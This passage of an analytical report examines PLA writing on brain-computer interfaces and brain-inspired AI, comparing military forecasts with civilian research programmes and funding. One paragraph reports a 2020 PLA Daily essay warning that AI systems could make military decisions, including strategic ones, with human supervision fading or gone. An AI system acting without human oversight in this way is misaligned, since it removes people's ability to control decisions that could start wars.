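bits. Take a "speller", an on-screen keyboard for the brain, with 36 symbols and 95 per cent accuracy. Each selection carries 5.17 − 0.07 − 0.47 = 4.63 bits. With one selection every ten seconds, that makes about 28 bits a minute. A real civilian speller by Bai and colleagues (2023), in *A hybrid P300-SSVEP brain-computer interface speller*, came very close to this, with 94.8 per cent accuracy and 28.64 bits a minute.

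NUDT's own speller was nearly twice as fast and about nine years older. Yin Erwei, Zhou Zongtan, Hu Dewen and colleagues identified each symbol by two coordinates, reading one from the P300 and the other from the SSVEP at the same time. They reported an average of 53.06 bits a minute across 14 healthy volunteers, after accounting for pauses and time spent correcting errors. *Recent applications of EEG-based brain-computer-interface in the medical field* still quotes this figure.

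Tang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing SSVEP-Based BCI System towards Practical High-Speed Spelling*, did much better, averaging about 330 bits a minute. Their program stops reading brain signals as soon as it can reliably identify the key the user wants, instead of waiting a fixed time. The researchers work at Tianjin University and the military's China Astronaut Research and Training Center.

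| Channel | Bits per minute |
|---|---|
| Example speller, one symbol every ten seconds | 28 |
| NUDT speller | 53 |
| Tianjin and astronaut centre speller | 330 |
| Typing at 40 words a minute | about 1,030 |
| Talking at 150 words a minute | about 3,900 |

The figures for typing and talking assume five characters to a word, 36 equally likely symbols and no mistakes. Real language is more predictable, so the figures are too high, but they give a fair idea of the gap. Even the fastest of these spellers is only about a third as fast as an ordinary typist and a twelfth as fast as someone talking. The user also has to stare at a flickering keyboard. Because the signal depends mostly on where the user is looking, an eye-tracking camera could do much the same job without a cap.

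### What PLA laboratories have built

Steering a vehicle takes far less information than writing, and Hu's group has done well at it. Yu Yang and colleagues derived six commands for a car, including starting the engine, turning and reversing, from only two signals, imagined movements of the left and right hand. All five volunteers followed a set route, and the best of them did about as well as with manual control. The group's wheelchair, which *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (2025) cites, added the P300 and gave eight volunteers eleven functions. These good results from small groups of healthy people show that people can use EEG to pick from a short menu of commands, but not that it would work for a soldier who is running, sweating and under fire.

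Implants pick up a much clearer signal than EEG. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) describes an American experiment in which a person paralysed in all four limbs drove a production car remotely through electrodes in the brain. In China, Wang Changyong's group at AMMS has put implants in macaques and also works with EEG. The PLA General Hospital supported work at Nankai University on a less invasive method, in which surgeons pass electrodes up through the jugular vein to reach the brain's motor area. Both methods still require surgery, which a healthy officer would probably not accept without a very good reason.

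The best measure of NUDT's contribution comes from Hannas and colleagues, who collected 663 Chinese papers, mostly from 2020 onwards, that two neuroscientists judged relevant to enhancing healthy people's cognition. NUDT researchers were first authors of 24, which put the university tenth, while Tianjin University had 95. NUDT was also one of only two prominent institutions whose authors listed no second affiliation. The study deliberately leaves out military applications, so it is evidence of NUDT's skill in the field but not of the PLA's plans for it.

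Qiyuan Laboratory, some of whose staff helped write the 2026 survey of neuromorphic computing, has been hiring for this work since 2023. According to China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, it opened a department for "bio-intelligence" and advertised for brain-imaging specialists and a supervisor for an animal-testing facility. The adverts suggest that Qiyuan plans animal experiments. The laboratory's head, Major General Liao Xiangke of NUDT, said in November 2024 that its main focus was large language models.

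The most detailed proposal for soldiers is by Xiong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Computer Interface Technology for Future Battlefield*. They expect people and unmanned equipment to fight in mixed formations. Because controlling the equipment by hand is awkward in battle, they propose building the interface into the soldier's helmet, portable computer and weapon. This is a reasonable use for a slow channel. A soldier who has full hands and must keep quiet might be glad to choose "search that building" from a list of eight orders, which takes three bits at most. But the drones would then have to carry out the search by themselves.

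### Brain networking

In a *PLA Daily* article on 22 December 2017, scholars at NUDT went well beyond the idea of controlling machines and proposed "brain networking" (脑联网) to link commanders into a "combat brain". They expected it to improve commanders' decisions and their understanding of the battlefield. Kania adds that such a network could, hypothetically, speed up the flow of data between commanders and their units.

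At present, sending an eight-digit map reference from the brain would take about 47 seconds at the speed of NUDT's speller, compared with a few seconds over the radio. Receiving is harder still, because the system has to put information into a brain. In April 2019 researchers at the University of Washington published an experiment in which two people watched a game like Tetris and told a third, who could see only part of the screen, whether to rotate a block. EEG read the senders' choices. A magnetic pulse then made the receiver see a flash of light for "rotate", and no flash meant "leave it". Groups got about 81 per cent of the decisions right, but each message was a single yes or no.

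Kania mentions a Zhejiang University experiment as an early sign that brain networking might be possible. In her account, a person's brain signals guided a rat with implanted electrodes through a maze. In the 2016 paper in her notes, however, a computer directed the rats. The Zhejiang team published the human-guided version in 2019. The messages in that experiment were prompts to turn or keep going, much simpler than an assessment one commander might share with another. Wu Zhaohui, a co-author of the 2016 paper, later became vice minister of science and technology, and in a 2023 speech he called brain-computer intelligence an important direction for AI, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

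In a *PLA Daily* article of 26 April 2019, Wu Haitao predicts that linked brains will surpass weak AI, which handles only narrow tasks. In Kania's translation, Wu admits that the technologies are "far from mature" but is sure they will also overtake existing information technology. Wu imagines a brain-to-brain combat platform that combines battlefield perception, logistics, weapons and command so that a force can seize opportunities before they vanish.

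The passage that Kania translates gives no reason why the network must win. A group of people is more versatile than a narrow AI program whether their brains are connected or they use telephones. Wu would need to show that officers do better with their brains connected than with radios, maps and screens, and at the connection speeds measured so far, they would do worse.

There is little sign that anyone in the PLA pursued the proposal. A Wu Haitao co-wrote *Research progress in brain organoids in neural development and related diseases* (Yang, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a review in the AMMS journal *Military Medical Sciences*. Organoids here are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. This is probably the same Wu, since the name, field and journal all fit, but the name is common and the journal's page lists no affiliations. The review covers how the nervous system develops and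 what goes wrong in disease, which has nothing to do with connecting commanders, so even if this is the same Wu, it is evidence only that Wu's published work includes ordinary medical research.

There is more evidence of military interest in controlling machines with brain signals. NUDT co-sponsors a national competition for brain-computer interfaces, and a 2018 plan by the city of Tianjin called for research on brain-controlled unmanned systems and automatic sniper rifles. Secret experiments may also be under way in the military brain science programme. But *Cognitive Warfare*, a report by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, found no public evidence that China has working military interfaces in service, though the report is otherwise quick to credit China with advanced weapons of this kind.

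### Does hybrid intelligence lead to general machine intelligence?

Hannas and colleagues describe three routes Chinese scientists are taking towards advanced AI: modelling the brain's pathways, training on large datasets, and linking brains to computers. They think all three could lead to some kind of general intelligence, but that brain-computer links could also produce a hybrid still directed by human intentions.

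The PLA texts mostly treat hybrid intelligence as an alternative to a general machine. The combined system is general because it includes a person. If a brigade commander wearing an EEG cap defended a river well, the result would not show how the software would have performed alone. Testing that would require rerunning the battle without the commander.

An interface might still help engineers build a more general machine. Researchers at MIT showed in 2017 that EEG could detect a person's reaction to a robot's mistake quickly enough for the robot to correct itself, and a machine could learn from such reactions. But a judgement of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit of information, while developers train large language models on trillions of words. Implants may help more in the long run, because they could show neuroscientists how groups of neurons reach a decision. Engineers would need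 that knowledge to copy human judgement, and Mu-ming Poo considered it still crude.

Hybrid systems depend on progress in AI much more than AI depends on them. An operator who can send only 28 bits a minute can choose a drone's task but can't fly it, so the machine has to handle the rest. The slower the link, the more capable the machine has to be. A military that uses EEG caps for hybrid intelligence therefore still faces the difficulties of building good autonomous systems.

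Liu's claim that the combination gives the best result can also be tested. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments in which people and AI worked on tasks separately and together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. None of the experiments connected people's brains to a computer, and a closer link might change the result. But if the same pattern holds in a headquarters, hybrid intelligence would be the highest form only while officers remain better than the machine at the task.

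## Which capabilities the authors expect, and by when

He Fuchu, Li Minghai and the other PLA authors who forecast brain-like or autonomous machines give no year for them. They expect the machines "in the future", after some further technical advance, or as the last of several stages. Years such as 2030 and 2035 come from government and Party plans, which set goals for Chinese AI and for the PLA as a whole.

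The forecasts also cover very different capabilities. An army would benefit from a low-power chip, a program that recognises a new type of vehicle from three photographs, a drone that learns during a battle or a missile battery that fires by itself, but none of these would be general military intelligence. Only human-level judgement across many different tasks would qualify, and PLA authors are vaguest about that capability.

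### He Fuchu, August 2017

He Fuchu published the forecast soon after the reforms brought scientists into the leadership of AMS, in an essay on the future direction of the worldwide revolution in military affairs. In Kania's translation it starts from biology. Research that crosses biology with other sciences will push combat platforms towards merging with their human operators and towards intelligentization. Systems that process information as the human brain does will then achieve "revolutionary breakthroughs", of which He Fuchu lists four:

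- high-performance computing that uses little power
- highly intelligent autonomous decision-making
- active learning
- continuous increases in intelligentization

These are supposed to help produce highly intelligent, autonomous combat forces. The essay does not predict that such forces will be able to exercise judgement across tasks. A drone swarm that could only hunt for radars would still be an autonomous combat force.

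He Fuchu writes that everything in the passage "will" happen, but gives no date more specific than "in the future". He deserves more attention than most essayists because he also joined the CMC's Science and Technology Commission in 2016. But he is a genomics researcher who had argued since 2015 that biotechnology would be the new commanding heights of military competition, and he also predicted weapons made from living organisms. His forecast about brain-like computing was part of that campaign. It is much better evidence of what a senior scientist wanted the PLA to take seriously than of what engineers thought they could build.

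### Li Minghai, January 2019

Li Minghai works at NDU, as Iida and The Washington Times (2019) say, not at NUDT, where Kania places Li. Li signed *用智能化应对网络空间战* ("Using intelligentization to respond to cyberspace warfare"), a February 2018 commentary on the website of the newspaper *Global Times*, as deputy director of NDU's training centre for war and crisis response. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, give nearly the same post and add the rank of senior colonel. The two universities are easy to confuse because their Chinese names (国防大学 and 国防科技大学) differ by two characters. The affiliation matters here because Li, like most NDU authors, was writing about command and not reporting on a prototype.

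In the essay, published in *PLA Daily* on 15 January 2019, Li argues that the mechanism for winning intelligentized war lies in algorithms. According to The Washington Times, Li expects the side with better algorithms to predict how a battle will develop, choose the best way to fight it and so win before it starts. Quantum computing would speed this up exponentially. AI-flown aircraft would quickly defeat all advanced fighters, and a large cluster of robots might release more power than a nuclear explosion.

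According to Iida's summary, Li describes three kinds of decision-making. In the first, people make the choices that call for artistry and machines do the calculating. The second runs through the "cloud brain", the network hub. In the third, "neural network decision", AI makes strategic decisions without human involvement. Li says this third kind depends on further progress in neural networks. The summary does not specify that those networks would be brain-inspired in any strict sense, so progress in ordinary deep learning would be enough.

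In the English version of Iida's article, the third kind involves AI acquiring the ability to "deepen self-awareness", which suggests a conscious machine. The Japanese original uses 自己深化, roughly "deepening itself", which is closer to a program that improves itself. The English version also gives the name of Yuan Yi of AMS as "Yuan Yun", apparently because the Japanese form of the character for Yi is read *yun* in Chinese, so the Japanese text is safer to rely on.

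The claim about weapons that reason and judge about as well as a person is less well supported. Kania cites Li's essay for it only in a footnote, as one example. Neither Iida nor The Washington Times mentions such weapons in describing the essay, and the claim's wording closely resembles *PLA Daily*'s October 2016 definition of "imitating the brain". Li may well have repeated that definition, but Kania describes the weapons as a potential development and gives no date for them.

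Li's 2018 commentary was more cautious, or at least more conventional. In it, the machine's speed and strength help people think faster and more accurately, and people still make the final judgement. Eleven months later, Li presented that arrangement as the first of three stages. Brent Eastwood, an outside analyst, noted at the time that Li gave no concrete steps for getting from one stage to the next. In *A Smarter Battlefield* (2019), Eastwood thought that even the cloud brain was decades away.

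### The ladder with "brain-like" at the top

Kania reports an expectation that combat platforms will progress from "informatization" to "low intelligentization" and then to "brain-like high intelligentization", and that brain-like chips will help make them more autonomous. This is the closest thing to a schedule for brain-inspired weapons in this literature, but it is unclear who stated it.

Kania does not say who proposed the ladder. The footnote reads "Ibid.", as does the one before it, and both lead back to an *Economics Daily* report of 25 December 2017 on a seminar about brain-computer interfaces and intelligent control. But the earlier "Ibid." is attached to a quotation from the designer of Brain Talker, a chip that Xinhua reported as newly unveiled in May 2019, and a 2017 newspaper report is unlikely to contain that quotation. An editor probably added or moved a note, which left "Ibid."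 pointing to the wrong source. The ladder could come from a speaker at the seminar, coverage of the chip or some other text, so calling it a PLA position would be a guess.

The forecast gives the order of the stages but not their dates. If low intelligentization arrived in 2030, brain-like weapons could follow in 2035 or 2135 and the forecast would still hold. It could fail only if the top stage arrived before the middle one, and even that would be hard to establish, because Kania reports no test for telling "low" from "high".

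Chinese military writing often describes war as developing in stages. A *PLA Daily* essay of 20 June 2019 on "war design" lists wars of cold weapons, firearms, mechanization and informatization, and says war is now moving towards an advanced stage of informatization with increasingly intelligent features. It gives no year for the next stage. According to the essay, a new form of war exists once equipment, then the organisation of forces, and then the way they fight have all changed in kind, with equipment the decisive factor. The essay also quotes Mao's 1938 warning that an army which does not forecast war can only be led around by it.

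The stages also overlap in practice. In October 2017 the Party set the PLA the goal of basically completing mechanization by 2020, when informatization was already well under way and *PLA Daily* had been promising human-like robots for a year. Authors can also describe the same stages but disagree about how fast change will come. Iida traces the argument over whether intelligentized war will be a revolution or an extension of informatized war to different expectations of AI. Authors who think AI will soon replace or surpass human intelligence expect a break, while those who think it will slowly supplement human intelligence expect continuity.

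### The forecasts compared

In *PLA Daily* in December 2019, Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming predicted drones that would use big data and deep learning to find their own targets, tell friend from enemy and attack. An essay in the same newspaper on 7 May 2020 treats much the same prospect as a danger (PLA Daily, 2020). It warns that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, and describes AI systems picking out missile silos and aircraft carriers as soon as a war begins. Because each side would have so little time to react, both would be tempted to strike first.

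| Capability | Author, institution and year | What the author expects | Date or stage | How firmly | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power computing | He Fuchu, AMS, 2017 | Revolutionary breakthroughs | "In the future" | Certain | Kania's translation |
| Recognition with little data | Yu Shan, Chinese Academy of Sciences (civilian), 2016 | Learning from a few examples, as people do | None | Hoped for | Chinese original |
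| Learning during combat | He Fuchu, AMS, 2017 | Active learning, though not explicitly in combat | "In the future" | Certain | Kania's translation |
| Autonomous decision | He Fuchu, AMS, 2017 | Highly intelligent decisions and autonomous forces | "In the future" | Certain | Kania's translation |
| Autonomous decision | Li Minghai, NDU, 2019 | Strategic decisions without people | After advances in neural networks | Conditional | Iida's summary |
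| Autonomous decision | Yuan Yi and co-authors, AMS, 2019 | Machine command of air, missile and network defence | None, but the shift has begun | Recommended | Iida's summary |
| Autonomous decision | Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming, *PLA Daily*, 2019 | Drones that find, identify and attack targets | None | Certain | Iida's summary |
| Autonomous decision | Essay in *PLA Daily*, 2020 | Human supervision fading or disappearing | None | Possible, as a danger | Chinese original |
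| More autonomous platforms | Unidentified, 2019 or earlier | "Brain-like high intelligentization" | Last of three stages | Expected | Kania's paraphrase |
| Human-level judgement | Song Wen and co-authors, *PLA Daily*, 2016 | Machines that recognise, reason and judge like people | Already in service | Stated as fact | Chinese reprint |
| Human-level judgement | Li Minghai, NDU, 2019 (uncertain) | Weapons that reason and judge like people | None | A potential | Kania's paraphrase |

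The table's row on recognition with little data cites a civilian because none of these military authors clearly promises that capability, although advocates of brain-inspired AI emphasize it. Zhou and Gao's drones depend on large amounts of data. The table also leaves out the most confident forecast, Wu Haitao's, because Wu was predicting that linked human brains would "inevitably" triumph.

Only the last two rows cover general intelligence, and neither specifies how many kinds of task the machines would handle. Analysts sometimes look for a clearer statement in the *Science of Military Strategy*, an NDU textbook. Peyton Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) that the 2020 edition "opens the door to speculation about AGI". Mayer also claims that Chinese writers treat AGI as an extension of intelligentization, but cites a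 2024 article for this rather than the textbook, and gives no date for AGI.

### Official dates

| Target year | Goal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mechanization basically complete, major progress in informatization | Party congress, October 2017 |
| 2027 | The PLA's goal for its centenary | Party Central Committee, October 2020 |
| 2030 | World leadership in AI | State Council's AI plan, July 2017 |
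| 2035 | Modernization of defence and the armed forces basically complete | Party congress, October 2017 |
| Mid-century | "World-class" armed forces | Party congress, October 2017 |

The AI plan of July 2017 lists brain-inspired intelligence among the fields in which China should achieve major breakthroughs by 2030, alongside autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. A month later, He Fuchu forecast "revolutionary breakthroughs" in brain-like processing, but he does not mention the 2030 deadline in the passage. These statements don't show that AMS expected brain-like weapons by 2030, because the plan sets a goal for national research and doesn't define a breakthrough. Even if a laboratory made a breakthrough in 2030, the PLA would need years to turn it into a weapon and train units to use it.

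The military targets are even less useful for dating the expected capabilities. An army can modernize by 2035 with better missiles, radios and logistics, without any brain-inspired AI. The 2027 centenary goal is vague in its public form, and Li's essay came out almost two years before the Central Committee announced it.

Scientists have been more willing than officers to give a time frame. *脑科学与类脑研究概述* ("An overview of brain science and brain-inspired research"), by Poo, Xu and Tan (2016), describes trends over the next 15 years, to about 2031, and the major scientific problems that researchers might solve in that time. *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and outlook"), a 2018 survey by Wu Fei, Yang Chunhua and colleagues, covers brain-inspired computing and looks five years ahead. One co-author, Li Deyi, lists AMS as an address. The survey is the only paper with a military author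 that gives a time frame, but its five-year outlook recommends topics for the National Natural Science Foundation to fund and does not predict what a weapon would do in 2023.

Some Chinese writers evidently thought a timetable was lacking. China Policy's undated digest, *military AI key to future wars*, describes an article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to the digest, the article says that people and machines will soon make decisions jointly and that intelligent weapons will soon be a major part of the armed forces. But its recommendations to the authorities include drawing up road maps and schedules.

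### How the forecasts have done

Most of the forecasts in the table can't be checked on a particular date, unlike the PLA's target of completing mechanization by 2020. In November 2020 the defence ministry announced that the PLA had basically met that target, although "basically" leaves some doubt about whether it was fully met.

**Low-power computing** has advanced since 2017, with power savings on neuromorphic hardware that range from modest to large. He Fuchu's forecast gave no figure, so it can't be tested against these savings, which could be read as the start of a revolution or as ordinary progress. The field is also still working towards low power, which Yang and colleagues list with strong generalisation as a goal of brain-inspired AI.

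**Recognition with little data** has partly arrived, but through large models rather than closer copying of the brain. Several of these forecasts, including this one, are hard to score because the author predicts both a capability and its cause, and the capability can arrive through a different cause.

In forecasting **learning during combat**, He Fuchu probably used "active learning" to mean that a machine learns on its own initiative. The term also has a technical sense in machine learning, where a program picks out the examples it is least sure about and asks a person to label them, which saves labelling the rest. Researchers were doing this in the 1990s, so in that sense the forecast had already come true when He Fuchu made it. To show that it can learn on its own initiative in war, a drone would have to finish a battle better at its job than it began, without an engineer retraining it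 in between and without learning the wrong lessons from enemy decoys. No PLA body has published such a result.

**Autonomous decision** is a broad category, and its weaker forms were already decades old. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without waiting for a person. Yuan Yi and co-authors recommend machine command of missile defence, which would extend that practice. Li's claim about fighter aircraft is bolder and easier to check. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced American F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights, and in 2023 the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 against one with a human pilot. Both programs were built with ordinary machine learning rather than brain-inspired methods. Li was right about the direction, but the simulated contest gave the program perfect information about its opponent's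 position, and neither event comes close to showing that AI can defeat all advanced fighters.

Li forecasts that AI will make strategic decisions without people. As far as outsiders can tell, this has not happened in any armed force. Li set no deadline, so the forecast can't be proved wrong by any particular date.

The 2016 claim that robots with **human-level judgement** were already in service has clearly failed. It could be disproved because it was about the present. Li's essay has a similar weakness. According to The Washington Times, it describes a Russian assault in Syria in late 2015 with ten ground robots and a drone, which supposedly killed 70 fighters. The robots usually named in that story worked by remote control, so even if the assault took place as described, people made the judgements. The essay also describes a drone the size of a beetle that scans a soldier's face and strikes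 the head. That sounds very like *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film released in November 2017 by campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. Li may have taken the example from the film, directly or through a news report.

Analysts in Taiwan and Japan have instead looked at what the PLA has done to prepare. In October 2020 Hsieh Yu-lin, writing in a Taiwanese air force journal, placed the PLA at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing. In the same month, Iida saw no sign that the PLA was reorganising units or fielding equipment specifically for intelligentized war. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, judged that the programme could not go according to plan, partly because of American technology restrictions. They expected the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular fields of combat and using existing equipment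 in new ways. These judgements concern military AI in general, and the only sequence of development stages that mentions brain-inspired weapons puts them last.

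## What the military writing adds to civilian research programmes

PLA authors took most of their ideas about brain-inspired AI from civilian scientists. Even the argument that it mattered for weapons had appeared in a civilian paper three months before the *PLA Daily* article of October 2016. PLA essayists add proposals for military uses, but they usually don't explain how to build the machines. The designs and experiments that PLA engineers add are usually not intended for a military use. None of the main PLA texts documents a funded military programme for brain-inspired AI or a system in service.

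### The China Brain Project

The Ministry of Science and Technology organised more than ten meetings of experts over two years to plan the China Brain Project, according to Poo and colleagues. The experts agreed on a main body of basic research on how the brain produces thought, with two wings covering brain disease and brain-inspired technology. In their diagram of the plan, Poo and colleagues pair brain-inspired technology with industrial development and national security.

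The State Council included the project in its five-year science plan of July 2016. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *China AI-Brain Research* that brain science and brain-inspired research came fourth on the plan's list of major projects, while AI was not listed separately.

The ministry's 2021 call for applications, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*, offered about 3.15 billion yuan (roughly $490 million at the time) for 59 research directions, with most projects to run for five years. By Poo and colleagues' figures, the main state research programmes had spent about 1.4 billion yuan on brain science under the national plan that began in 2006, and the National Natural Science Foundation had spent nearly 2 billion more. The 2021 call alone therefore nearly matched about a decade of earlier spending.

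Most of that money was probably for neuroscience and medicine. Of the 59 directions, 15 are for young scientists. Among the 44 main ones, 22 concern how the brain works, seven concern disease and only six concern brain-inspired machines. The ministry published a total budget but no breakdown by area, so the share for brain-inspired machines is unknown.

Five of the six machine directions bear directly on the military argument:

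| Direction | Some of the targets |
|---|---|
| Chip made of memristors or similar devices | At least 100 million devices on one chip, 500 trillion operations a second at peak, and 50 trillion operations a second per watt |
| Chip that learns while in use | Space for at least 32 megabytes of connection weights, and three kinds of learning task with spiking networks |
| Spiking networks | Performance within 2 per cent of a conventional network on at least two kinds of task, at clearly lower power |
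| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on brain-inspired chips | Transfer to a new task from no more than 20 examples, at least five goals, and at least three machines interacting in real time |
| Unmanned systems | Whole tasks on battery power in unfamiliar surroundings, and a swarm that both cooperates and competes |

These are numerical engineering targets. For example, a memristor chip that only just met its two minimum figures would use 10 watts for arithmetic at peak speed, which a small drone could supply. No PLA essay on brain-inspired weapons gives numbers of this kind.

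In the reinforcement learning direction, the ministry hoped that such learning would come closer to a more advanced 人工通用智能. This term rearranges the usual Chinese term for general AI to match the English "artificial general intelligence". Hannas, Chang and colleagues, in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), consider this word order much rarer and probably copied from the English. It leaves almost no ambiguity in 通用, and the civilian document that uses it is four years older than Rong and Hu's essay on AGI.

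The direction on unmanned systems is the closest to a military requirement. The ministry wanted machines that could finish a task without prior knowledge of their surroundings, survive in uncooperative ones, and match or approach human ability at exploring targets, managing energy and avoiding danger. Applicants also had to demonstrate a swarm in "adversarial games". These abilities would be useful on a battlefield, but also in disaster rescue or robot football, and the ministry named no military user. Still, a PLA author who proposed brain-inspired drone swarms after 2021 would have added very little to what the ministry had already requested.

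The draft of the previous year's call, *科技创新2030—“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, already described the swarm in nearly the same words. The ministry later doubled the learning chip's minimum memory from 16 to 32 megabytes and added that the design should differ from an accelerator for ordinary neural networks. The second change excluded chips that leading Chinese scientists were calling brain-inspired five years earlier.

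### The Academy of Sciences papers of 2016

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from papers by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). In January 2016, Zeng Yi, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu set the aim of reaching and eventually going beyond human-level intelligence, in a passage that Hannas and colleagues translate. In July, the Academy's bulletin published a special issue, including the overview by Poo Mu-ming, Xu Bo and Tan Tieniu, to prepare for the China Brain Project.

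Poo and colleagues made the familiar complaints that AI adapted badly, was narrow and used too much energy. They called it narrow because speech recognition, image processing and translation used separate models that could not share what they had learned. Their example of high energy use was AlphaGo, which ran on 1,202 processor cores and 176 graphics processors.

They then made the military case themselves. They wrote that military powers were already competing to build intelligent weapons, and cited the American X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and the four-legged robot BigDog. They compared a large country without intelligent technology in its services, industry and armed forces to a dwarf fighting a giant. They also expected brain-inspired computing to bring rapid advances in defence, industry, farming and finance.

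In the same issue, Tao Jianhua and Chen Yunji (2016) defined brain-inspired intelligence as machine intelligence that draws on the brain's nerves or on human thought and behaviour. Their paper, *Current Status and Consideration on Brain-like Computing Chip and Brain-like Intelligent Robot*, therefore covers two kinds of brain-inspired chip. IBM's TrueNorth imitates neurons, while Cambricon, from Chen's own institute, runs ordinary deep neural networks. Tao and Chen counted Cambricon as brain-inspired because it supports a model of human perception. They reported that TrueNorth recognised about 90 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with more than 99 per cent for deep networks.

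Their definition was therefore wide enough to include most of modern AI, but the ministry's 2021 call used a much narrower one for the learning chip. Military authors who praise "brain-inspired" chips rarely say which definition they mean.

### A military forecast and its civilian counterpart

He Fuchu's August 2017 forecast contains most of the same points as Poo and colleagues' overview, published 13 months earlier. The comparison uses Kania's translation of the forecast and the Chinese text of the overview.

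| Subject | Poo and colleagues, 2016 | He Fuchu, 2017 | What He Fuchu adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | AI uses far more power than the brain | High-performance computing on little power | Nothing |
| Learning | Machines should learn by themselves | Active learning | Nothing |
| Decision | The brain perceives, analyses and decides with one system | Highly intelligent autonomous decisions | Stronger wording |
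| Generality | AI cannot carry knowledge from one task to another | No mention | Nothing, and the point is missing |
| Use | Industry, farming, finance and defence | Highly intelligent, autonomous combat forces | A military product |

He Fuchu also predicts that combat platforms will merge with their human operators, a prediction that is not in the overview. It is not known whether he had read the overview. Its arguments were common by 2017, so he could have found them elsewhere.

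More surprisingly, He Fuchu left out Poo and colleagues' goal of a single system that could handle many tasks, as the brain does, though a military author interested in an artificial commander might have been expected to adopt it. He kept the parts that would improve any autonomous weapon. If the passage is typical of what senior PLA scientists took from the civilian literature, they were less interested in general intelligence than the civilian researchers were.

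### A four-level test

A simple test separates what military authors borrowed from what they contributed. A text may:

1. restate civilian or foreign goals or findings
2. add a military requirement, meaning a task, condition or limit that comes from war
3. report the authors' own design or experiment
4. document a funded military programme or a system in service, with details that others can check

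A text can reach one level without reaching those below it. Asserting that a system exists is not enough for level 4, so the 2016 article, which does not name its robots, does not reach it. The last column of the table gives the form in which each text is known.

| Text | Levels | Reason | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song Wen and co-authors, *PLA Daily*, 2016 | 1, 2 | Civilian definition and a list of military uses | Chinese reprint |
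| He Fuchu, AMS, 2017 | 1, 2 (barely) | Civilian goals with autonomous forces as the result | Translation |
| Liu Guozhi, CMC, 2017 | 1 | Hybrid intelligence was already in the national AI plan | Translation |
| NUDT scholars on brain networking, 2017 | 2 | Links commanders' brains, with no design | Summary |
| Li Minghai, NDU, 2019 | 2 | Network hub for scattered units, and machine strategy | Summary |
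| Yuan Yi and co-authors, AMS, 2019 | 2 | Divides authority over firing, campaigns and war | Summary |
| Wu Haitao, AMMS, 2019 | 2 | Brain-to-brain combat platform, with no design | Translation |
| Xu Chunlei and co-authors, *PLA Daily*, 2020 | 2 | Command systems that extend the commander's brain | Summary |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | Brain interface in a soldier's helmet and weapon | Original |
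| Rong and Hu, *PLA Daily*, 2025 | 2 | Limits of AGI in war, but about large models | Translation |
| Huo and colleagues, PLA Information Engineering University, 2023 | 1 | Survey of methods for spiking networks | Original |
| Gao and colleagues, including NUDT and AMS, 2026 | 1 | Survey of chips and software, partly on a defence grant | Original abstract |
| Wang Weidong, PLA General Hospital, 2024 and 2025 | 3 | Own computing unit, without tests or a combat use | Original |
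| NUDT chip designs and mapping software, 2022 and 2023 | 3 | Measured results, without a military task | Original |
| Hu Dewen's group, NUDT, speller and car | 3 | Experiments with volunteers, without a military task | Original and later reviews |
| Jia and colleagues, NDU, 2025 | 2, 3 | Virtual commander for testing joint plans | Original abstract |
| Other war-game programs, 2013 to 2024 | 2, 3 | Simulated air defence, planning and similar tasks | Original |

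Only the virtual commander and the other war-game programs combine a military requirement with an original design. Their engineers borrow from psychology or standard machine learning, and use no neurons or brain-inspired chips. The people who describe what war demands and those who build spiking hardware publish separately, so nothing in the table combines a military requirement with a design that is brain-inspired in the strict sense.

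An ordinary engineering paper with a military purpose could close that gap. For example, an engineer could require a reconnaissance drone to recognise a camouflaged vehicle from three photographs, with no radio link and two watts of power, and then test a spiking chip against a conventional one on that task. The ministry's 2021 call, with its limits on examples, accuracy and power, is closer to this than any of the PLA essays.

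Civilian officials have sometimes been more specific about weapons than military writers. Tianjin's 2018 city plan, which includes automatic sniper rifles and brain-controlled unmanned systems, would reach level 2 more easily than He Fuchu's essay.

No text reaches level 4. This is only limited evidence that no such programme exists, because a military programme has good reasons not to publish. American programmes are much easier to document. Tao and Chen reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been funding IBM's brain-inspired chips since 2008. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the defence laboratory grant behind the 2026 survey. The difference in documentation could come from secrecy, less Chinese activity, or both.

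### Shared people, money and laboratories

China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard to separate the military and civilian literatures completely. In February 2017 a group including Zhang Xu, then at CAS, published a plan for Chinese neuroscience and brain-inspired AI after consulting more than a hundred experts. According to Hannas and colleagues, the plan called for reconciling military and civilian interests as part of a wider effort to coordinate national, local and private projects. Zhang, who later defined the field for *Global Times*, had graduated from the Fourth Military Medical University.

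Joint authorship is the most visible link between military and civilian research. Tsinghua engineers wrote the 2026 chip survey with colleagues from NUDT and AMS, and Tianjin University developed its fast brain speller with the military's astronaut centre. Some researchers hold posts in both. Wang Feiyue, who works on intelligent control, has senior positions at NUDT and CAS's Institute of Automation, according to CSET in *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023).

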